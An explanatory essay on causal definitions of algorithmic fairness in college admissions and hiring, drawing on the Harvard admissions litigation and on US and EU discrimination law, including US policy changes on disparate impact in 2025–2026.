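Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, show that luck alone can also lead to a lottery. In their example, a grade is the sum of ability, a fixed bias for or against the applicant's group, and normally distributed luck. If the applicant's luck might have been different in the other group, only a lottery satisfies counterfactual fairness. They would rather subtract the bias from the grade and admit applicants based on the adjusted grade.

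Data often can't show whether the effect on scores is fixed or variable, because each applicant has only one score. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, by Ricardo Silva, one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, points out that even an experiment may not distinguish the two. A college's choice between two cut-offs and a lottery could therefore depend on an untestable assumption.

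### Blocking only the direct path

A rule against the direct effect requires that the decision stay the same when the applicant's race is changed and their actual score is kept. There are no other scores to average over, so the requirement is d(0, t) = d(1, t) at every score t. The college can still prefer high scores to low ones, and no lottery follows. The lottery theorem gives the same result, because it lets decisions depend on anything the blocked path leaves unchanged, which here includes the score.

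Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a more general result, that almost every path-specific rule leads to strongly dominated policies. An undominated policy has one cut-off per group, so with two groups the college can adjust only two numbers. Because the college must fill its places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, and a typical fairness rule imposes more conditions than a single adjustable cut-off can satisfy. Any exception depends on a coincidence that a slight change in the population would remove.

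This theorem doesn't cover the direct path, so it doesn't show whether equal treatment at equal scores is dominated. It assumes that an applicant's value as a member of group 0 and their value as a member of group 1 have a joint density, meaning that the possible pairs of values fill an area instead of lying on a curve. When only race changes, both values depend on the same score, so all the pairs lie on a curve.

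With a single cut-off for everyone, the simulated college would fill its places at about 56 points. By an approximate calculation from the simulation's equations, applicants with that score have a 65% chance of graduating if they are in group 0 and 59% if they are in group 1. A college that cared only about graduation would therefore set a higher cut-off for group 1. Compared with that policy, the single cut-off admits more of group 1 but produces slightly fewer graduates, and it is the best policy for someone whose λ is about 0.05.

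If group 1 applicants were more likely to graduate than group 0 applicants with the same score, moving a few places from group 0 to group 1 would increase both the number of graduates and diversity, so the single cut-off would be dominated. In a similar simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, minority applicants are less likely to graduate than majority applicants with the same test score, but more likely to graduate than majority applicants with the same test score and résumé rating, so the direction of the difference depends on whether the college can see the ratings.

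A rule against direct effects avoids the lottery, but it can still harm the group it is supposed to protect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a real case. It uses the term "anti-classification" for the requirement that people who differ only in protected attributes get the same decision, which is the direct-effect rule in this example. Women are usually less likely than men with similar records to commit a violent crime in the future, so a risk score that ignores gender overestimates women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have therefore adopted gender-specific tools.

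### Rules that hold on average

Many criteria, including those of Nabi and Shpitser and of Plečko and Bareinboim, require the forbidden effect to be zero only on average. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that the lottery theorem doesn't apply when a criterion conditions on only part of what the college sees. They say the resulting policies are typically still dominated, but their general theorem assumes that the criterion holds separately in at least two categories of applicants. A single average over the whole population doesn't meet that assumption.

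The simulation provides a counterexample. Race has no confounders in the simulation, so admitting the top half of each group makes the average total effect zero. This policy is also undominated, because it is the best one for someone whose λ is about 0.2. The table compares it with the other two policies, again using approximate calculations from the equations.

| Policy | Effect removed | Group 1 students admitted | Share of admitted students who graduate |
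|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Total effect, at every score | 16,700 | 62% |
| Top half of each group | Total effect, on average | 16,700 | 77% |
| Single cut-off | Direct effect, at every score | 10,300 | 79% |

The lottery is much worse than admitting the top half of each group, which is equally diverse and produces about 7,500 more graduates among the 50,000 admitted. It is harder to choose between admitting the top half of each group, which is more diverse, and using the single cut-off, which produces more graduates. The average rule achieves its result by giving up protection for individuals, since it allows applicants with equal scores to be treated unequally.

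### Objections to the utility function

A policy is dominated only relative to a particular set of goals. The utility function in this simulation rewards admitting people who will graduate, whether or not admission helps them do so. An applicant with a preparation of 3 has a 95% chance of graduating if admitted and a 92% chance if rejected, because they can attend another college. For an applicant with a preparation of 0, the chances are 50% and 38%. Admitting the first applicant yields more utility, although admission raises the second applicant's chance of graduating by about four times as much. Someone who wanted to increase the total number of graduates would rank applicants differently. The lottery would still be dominated, but the single cut-off probably would be too, because the highest scorers gain least from admission.

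Nilforoshan and colleagues call λ an "arbitrary constant", and Jørgensen and colleagues propose a principled way to set it. The analyst first chooses "essential features", which would be legitimate grounds for a decision even if they were strongly correlated with race. A utility function is fair if someone who knew these features could gain nothing from also knowing the applicant's race. If the test score is the only essential feature, the analyst adjusts λ until the best policy based on race and score treats applicants with the same score the same way, regardless of race. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' simulation, that value is about 0.05.

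Jørgensen and colleagues' own simulation also has 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. Making the utility function fair in this way required a penalty of 0.07 for each majority student admitted.

| | Original utility | Adjusted utility |
|---|---|---|
| All graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The college admitted about 2,000 more minority students and had 97 fewer graduates overall. This method keeps the policy undominated, but the analyst still has to judge which features are essential. If graduation itself were the essential feature, the original utility function would already be fair and would need no adjustment. The analyst now chooses features instead of an arbitrary number, and that choice is at least easier to argue about.

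Silva objects that counterfactual fairness was meant to filter the information a prediction may use, not to guarantee Pareto efficiency. A college could predict applicants' first-year grades from the filtered information, then allocate places by a separate rule that considers diversity. This works if the effect of race on scores is fixed, because the college can then calculate what each applicant would have scored in the other group. Otherwise it has to estimate that score from the applicant's race and actual score. If it then bases admission only on those estimates, the lottery theorem applies to the whole procedure.

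Silva also questions whether a college should treat the chance of graduating as fixed. If students from a disadvantaged group fail more often for reasons outside their control, refusing them places protects them from wasted time and money only because they bear most of the loss when they fail. A college or government could share that loss, for instance by making it easier to transfer to a more suitable course.

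### Fairness as a right

Some people would keep a fairness rule even if every decision-maker in the simulation preferred another policy. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) says a fairness constraint can be seen either as a principle that applies whatever the results, or as a rule of thumb for achieving good outcomes that should be dropped when it harms the people it is meant to help. The paper considers both views defensible in principle, though its examples, from diabetes screening and ride-sharing, show the harm that constraints can do.

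The dominance results are a strong objection to the second view but not to the first. Someone who believes that applicants have a right to a decision unaffected by race values more than graduates and diversity, so the theorem does not cover their preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues make the related point that imposing a constraint implicitly changes the utility function, as if every forbidden policy were infinitely bad.

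The appeal to rights is more convincing for the direct effect than for the lottery. If the college rejects an applicant but admits someone of another race with the same score, the rejected applicant has a specific complaint about how the college treated them. The fact that the policy produced more graduates does not answer that complaint. Under the lottery, nobody has that complaint, but a well-prepared applicant from group 1 has no better chance than a poorly prepared one from either group. It is hard to see what interest of the well-prepared applicant a right to the lottery would protect.

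Even the right to equal treatment at equal scores is hard to defend when it harms the people who hold it. A woman kept in jail because of a gender-neutral risk score might prefer to waive that right. But if the court released her, a man with the same record could object that he was still in jail because of his sex. Anyone who treats the rule as a right has to decide whose claim prevails, and can't do so by counting how many people would benefit.

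## Harvard admissions: disputed mediators and what the law forbids

Treating applicants with equal scores equally is fair only if the scores are fair, and at Harvard College, admissions officers produce some of the scores themselves. In 2014, Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a membership organisation, sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian Americans. The main dispute was over the "personal rating", which may measure applicants' qualities or may already reflect their race. Here A is 0 for white applicants and 1 for Asian American applicants, and Y is admission. The mediators are the contents of the application and the ratings that officers give it.

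### The applicants and their ratings

Officers rate each applicant's academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities, usually from 1 (the best) to 5. The personal rating covers traits such as likeability, courage and kindness. The lawsuit made public unusually detailed figures on applicants to the classes of 2014 to 2019. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022) analysed these figures in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*. Arcidiacono was SFFA's expert witness, and Kinsler was a consultant to the group.

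| Share of applicants | White | Asian American |
|---|---|---|
| Academic rating of 1 or 2 | 45.3% | 60.2% |
| Extracurricular rating of 1 or 2 | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Athletic rating of 1 or 2 | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Personal rating of 1 or 2, from officers | 21.3% | 17.6% |
| Personal rating of 1 or 2, from alumni interviewers | 49.9% | 50.3% |
| Admitted | 4.9% | 5.1% |

The table leaves out recruited athletes, children of alumni, children of faculty and staff, and applicants on the dean's or director's interest lists. Harvard admitted 43.6% of these applicants and 5.5% of everyone else, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019), which tried the case.

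Before any adjustment, Harvard admitted Asian Americans at a slightly higher rate than white applicants. SFFA complained that Asian Americans' stronger records should have earned them an even higher rate. Among applicants in the top tenth for grades and test scores, Harvard admitted 15.3% of white applicants and 12.7% of Asian Americans.

### Two experts and four estimates

The economist David Card testified for Harvard. Both experts used logistic regression to estimate how much being Asian American changes the chance of admission with other variables held fixed. Arcidiacono and colleagues show how the estimate changes as they add variables. A coefficient of −0.47 means being Asian American multiplies the odds of admission by 0.63.

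| Variables held fixed | Coefficient for Asian American applicants |
|---|---|
| Demographic background | 0.06 |
| The above, plus grades and test scores | −0.43 |
| The above, plus school and neighbourhood | −0.38 |
| The above, plus Harvard's ratings except personal and overall | −0.47 |
| The above, plus the personal rating | −0.33 |

The last three rows apply to men whom Harvard did not class as disadvantaged. Logistic coefficients also change when one adds any good predictor of admission, even one unrelated to race, so percentage points give a better comparison.

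| Model | Personal rating left out | Personal rating held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono and colleagues | −1.02 points | −0.54 points |
| The trial court's version of Card's model | −0.34 points | −0.08 points, not significant |

The figures in the second row come from the 2020 appeal, *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard*. The appeals court attributes the −0.34 to SFFA's preferred model, but this is probably a mistake, because the figure is a third of Arcidiacono's published estimate and fits the trial court's description of Card's model without the rating.

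The personal rating changes the estimate by 0.26 to 0.48 points, and the experts' other choices change it by 0.46 to 0.68. Card included recruited athletes and other special applicants, while Arcidiacono left them out because he thought Harvard judged them differently. Card fitted a separate model for each year, and Arcidiacono pooled the years. Card also held parental occupation, intended career and staff interviews fixed. Arcidiacono omitted the first two mainly because Harvard's categories shifted from year to year. For example, many parents whom Harvard classed as low-skilled workers in one year would probably have counted as self-employed in the next. The rows also differ partly because the two models average over different applicants.

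These averages include many people with almost no chance of admission, so the appeals court reasoned that the −0.34 doesn't show that race matters for applicants with a realistic chance. Arcidiacono and colleagues' breakdown suggests that race matters most for those applicants. In their model, the penalty is 0.02 points for the weaker half of Asian American applicants and 6.2 points for the strongest tenth. It also varies by sex and background. An Asian American man who was not disadvantaged and had a 25% chance of admission would have had a 35% chance if he were white, while a disadvantaged Asian American woman's chance would have risen only from 25% to 27%.

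### What the personal rating measures

A hypothetical college shows why the personal rating is hard to handle. It admits 10% of applicants with a strong rating and 2% of the rest, whatever their race. Among applicants whose other recorded data match, 22% of white applicants and 18% of Asian Americans get a strong rating, so the admission rates are 3.76% for white applicants and 3.44% for Asian Americans. An analyst who holds the rating fixed finds a direct effect of zero, while one who leaves it out finds an effect of −0.32 percentage points for Asian Americans.

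If officers mark Asian Americans down because of their race, the −0.32 reflects discrimination by the college, and holding the rating fixed hides it. But if the ratings differ because the essays and letters of recommendation differ, the college treats equal applications equally, and leaving the rating out makes it appear to discriminate.

The quantity in dispute is a path-specific effect. Let R be the personal rating and L the letters, essays and other evidence behind it. The forbidden paths are the direct one and the one from race straight to the rating:

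E(Y(1, R(1, L(0)), L(0))) − E(Y(0))

In the first term, officers see an Asian American applicant with the letters and essays that applicant would have had if white. None of the paths through L is forbidden, so there is no recanting witness, and good records of L would be enough to identify the effect if there were no hidden confounding. But the experts' data contained only an overall score for each letter and no measure of the essays.

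Arcidiacono estimated that an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong personal rating and would have had a 21.6% chance without any effect of race. Harvard offered no competing model of the rating. Arcidiacono and colleagues give several reasons to blame bias:

- Asian Americans were stronger on the recorded traits that usually go with a high personal rating.
- Adding more variables enlarged the racial differences in the personal rating but generally shrank them in the other ratings, apart from the overall rating.
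- In the top academic tenth, 47% of African Americans, 34% of Hispanic applicants, 30% of white applicants and 22% of Asian Americans had strong personal ratings. The groups came in the same order in the overall rating, where Harvard openly allowed officers to consider race.
- A similar model for the University of North Carolina showed no difference between the personal ratings of white and Asian American applicants.

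Harvard replied that the rating contains information the other variables don't. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of white applicants had very strong recommendations, compared with 37% of Asian Americans. Card also testified that Arcidiacono's model explained little of the variation in personal ratings and so might omit something important.

The appeals court also noted that Asian Americans get higher academic ratings than their recorded data predict, which Arcidiacono attributed to unrecorded factors rather than race. The court saw no reason to rule out the same explanation for the personal rating. This objection is fair, since an unexplained difference doesn't prove bias in either direction. Arcidiacono and colleagues can partly answer it by pointing to how the two differences change when variables are added. Their further claim that Asian Americans are probably stronger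 on unrecorded traits too is less convincing, because some of those traits are in the letters, where Asian Americans did slightly worse than their grades would suggest.

The trial court thought teachers might be biased but considered this beyond Harvard's control, and it counted race as a direct cause only if it had an effect within the admissions process. An analyst following Greiner and Rubin's approach would make the same choice.

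### The courts' answers

The trial court heard evidence from both models and concluded that the gap in personal ratings "has not been fully and satisfactorily explained". It thought slight unconscious bias was possible but attributed most of the gap to recommendations, school achievements and real differences between applicants. If the estimated penalty changes in proportion to the share of the gap that is bias, this finding would put the penalty between 0.08 and about 0.21 points in the court's version of Card's model, and between 0.54 and 0.78 points in Arcidiacono's.

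The court found no intentional discrimination, and the appeals court upheld that finding as a reasonable choice between competing interpretations. The appeals court also noted that the penalty estimated without the personal rating was statistically significant in only one of the six years. The lack of significance in the other years is weak evidence against a penalty, because each year has only about a sixth of the data, though the estimated effect was positive in two years.

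In 2023, the Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds, holding that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unconstitutional (HR Dive, 2026). Harvard acknowledged that it sometimes favoured applicants because of their race. The trial court had found that race was decisive for about 45% of the African American and Hispanic applicants whom Harvard admitted. Without this preference, and with no other change, the African American share of students would have fallen from 14% to 6%. The lower courts had allowed the preference for the sake of diversity. The Supreme Court's ruling therefore forbade a direct effect of race that nobody disputed, and left the dispute about the personal rating unresolved.

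### Direct effects and disparate treatment

In American law, disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait. The condition in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* that "everything else had been the same" describes a direct effect. The Harvard case shows that this phrase is ambiguous, because "everything else" may or may not include a rating that the defendant produced.

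A direct effect also doesn't require intent. Under Title VI, the law that covers universities with federal funding, SFFA had to show that Harvard treated Asian Americans less favourably and with a discriminatory purpose. The appeals court's definition of intent included stereotyped thinking and "less conscious bias". The trial court, however, found no intentional discrimination, even though it thought a slight unconscious bias was possible. A disparate-treatment claim about a classifier would therefore depend on what its developers and users knew and wanted, even if the direct effect were large.

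Disparate treatment can also occur without a direct effect. An employer who requires a school diploma in order to exclude Black applicants discriminates intentionally, even though applicants with the same diploma get the same decision.

EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. It doesn't require intent, so it is closer to a direct effect. Deciding which situations are comparable is much like deciding which variables to hold fixed. But EU law counts some mediated effects as direct. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch employer refused to hire a pregnant woman because its insurer would not cover her maternity leave. The Court of Justice called this direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. In a causal graph, pregnancy would be a mediator between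 sex and hiring. The direct effect of sex could not be estimated among pregnant applicants, because there are no men to compare them with.

### Mediated effects, necessity and justification

American law also recognises disparate impact, the harm that a neutral practice does to a protected group, even if no one intended it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for better jobs. The Supreme Court ruled these requirements unlawful because they excluded Black workers at a much higher rate and the company had not shown that they predicted performance. A rule against direct effects would have allowed them if the company applied them equally to everyone.

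Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. A case has up to three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

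Federal guidelines from 1978 usually treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the first version of the university example, the rates are 40% and 60%, a ratio of two thirds, which would usually count as such evidence in a hiring case.

EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. This test, not the *Test-Achats* ruling, applies to insurers' use of variables correlated with sex.

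Business necessity resembles Kilbertus and colleagues' idea of a resolving variable, but an employer must prove business necessity, whereas a causal analyst can simply declare a mediator acceptable. Alternatives also matter under Title VII. Suppose two tests predict job performance equally well, but one produces a 20-point gap between groups and the other a 10-point gap. A path-specific rule that accepts test scores would allow either test, but an employer that refused to switch to the second could lose a Title VII case.

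| Legal category | Nearest causal idea | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Direct effect | Requires intent, and includes neutral rules chosen to exclude a group |
| EU direct discrimination | Direct effect | Includes some mediators, such as pregnancy |
| US disparate impact | Mediated effect without business necessity | Starts from the disparity that a practice produces, and considers alternatives |
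| EU indirect discrimination | Mediated effect without justification | Starts from the group's disadvantage, and requires proportionate means |

Neither disparate impact nor indirect discrimination requires proof that the trait affected the mediator. If a diploma requirement excludes more of one group, it doesn't matter whether the difference in schooling is an effect of race or comes from a confounder. Both concepts can therefore cover some of the disparity that counts as spurious in a causal analysis.

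### Corrections that use the attribute

Some methods of removing a direct effect, such as Nabi and Benkeser's closed-form correction, use A in each decision. Although this is meant to cancel discrimination, it looks like disparate treatment. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The 2023 Harvard ruling makes such a correction very risky for universities too.

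Employers have also lost a defence for favouring underrepresented groups. On June 29, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. The law firm Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

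Methods that use A only in training are easier to defend, because two applicants with the same inputs get the same score. But race still influences how much each input counts. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because of their racial pattern. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. A parity penalty, which changes a model until groups have similar results, is open to the same kind of complaint. Lindholm and colleagues' averaging method is easier to defend against it, because the method doesn't aim at any particular result for a group. It is uncertain whether American courts would accept that distinction.

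EU law allows some positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women, but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference that took individual candidates' circumstances into account. A formula that adds the same amount to every woman's score looks more like the preference rejected in *Kalanke*.

### American policy since April 2025

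Federal agencies have largely turned against disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 directed them to eliminate it from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). The EEOC had planned to focus on artificial intelligence in hiring, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the order makes it hard for the agency to bring cases over technology whose discriminatory effects are unintended.

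The Justice Department has issued a final rule removing disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which covers programmes with federal funding. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reports that the department issued the rule without taking public comments, and the Program expects other agencies to follow.

For employment, the most sweeping step was a June 9, 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026). The EEOC had asked whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the agency interprets and applies them, and the office said they are not. Under its approach, as Mondaq describes it, tests and background checks would count as job-related by default, and employers would be liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". In Kilbertus and colleagues' terms, this replaces the sceptic's viewpoint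 with the benevolent one, because almost any mediator is acceptable until someone shows it is absurd.

The opinion relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent Supreme Court decision that narrowed liability for discriminatory results under the Voting Rights Act. Former leaders of the employment agencies replied that the Supreme Court has long enforced both parts of Title VII without finding a constitutional conflict. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they also criticised the opinion for relying on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. Their reply is a strong objection to treating the question as settled, but *Callais* shows that the current court is willing to restrict liability for results, so disparate impact under Title VII may not survive a direct challenge.

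The opinion has already changed the agencies' rules. The 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule also tell employers how to prove that a test is related to the job. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that references to these guidelines were removed from federal hiring regulations on July 31, though federal agencies must still use job-related procedures. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to Ogletree Deakins' summary, the agency's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027.

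The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test for credit, effective July 21, 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervising lenders and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The bureau argues that the credit statute lacks the language about effects found in some other statutes. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree.

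None of these steps repeals a statute. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* (2026) notes that the June measures on employment are not binding. Title VII still provides for disparate impact, so workers can bring such claims themselves. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains that the Supreme Court has also recognised disparate impact under the federal laws on housing and on age discrimination in employment. Mortgage lenders therefore still face such claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the greatest change in credit cards, personal loans and other lending outside the housing law, and notes that state laws stay the same.

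### A classifier that blocks only direct effects

American federal agencies are now much less likely than in 2024 to challenge a hiring classifier in which the sensitive attribute has no direct effect, even if its mediators produce a large gap between groups. But the absence of a direct effect does not generally protect an employer from private claims under Title VII, from stricter state laws or from the EU's rules on indirect discrimination. A company that uses the classifier in both Chicago and Paris still needs evidence that its mediators are relevant and that no equally useful alternative would produce a smaller gap.

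A disparity can matter to federal agencies too. Ogletree Deakins compared several departments' new rules and found that they distinguish liability for an unintended disparity from the use of a disparity as evidence of intent. If a developer adds a weak predictor that excludes many more Black applicants than white ones and can't explain why, the disparity could still help to prove disparate treatment.

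In 2012, the EEOC warned employers that excluding everyone with a criminal conviction could have an unlawful disparate impact. In October 2026, it voted to rescind that guidance. A classifier that rejects everyone with a conviction, whatever their race, would satisfy a rule against direct effects. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) advises employers that federal, state and local hiring laws still matter.

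Human ratings are a harder problem. If a college trained a classifier on past decisions and blocked only the direct effect of race, the classifier would keep any penalty that officers had given Asian Americans on the personal rating, because the rating would count as an acceptable mediator. Adding points back to Asian Americans' ratings would require using race in each decision, which the 2023 ruling makes legally dangerous. This correction would also be unfair to other applicants if the gap came from real differences in recommendation letters.

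The college could instead change how officers produce the rating, for example by hiding applicants' names and race from whoever assigns it. In the summer before the trial, Harvard rewrote its instructions, explicitly directing officers not to consider race in the personal rating. A classifier trained on the earlier ratings would still inherit any bias in them.
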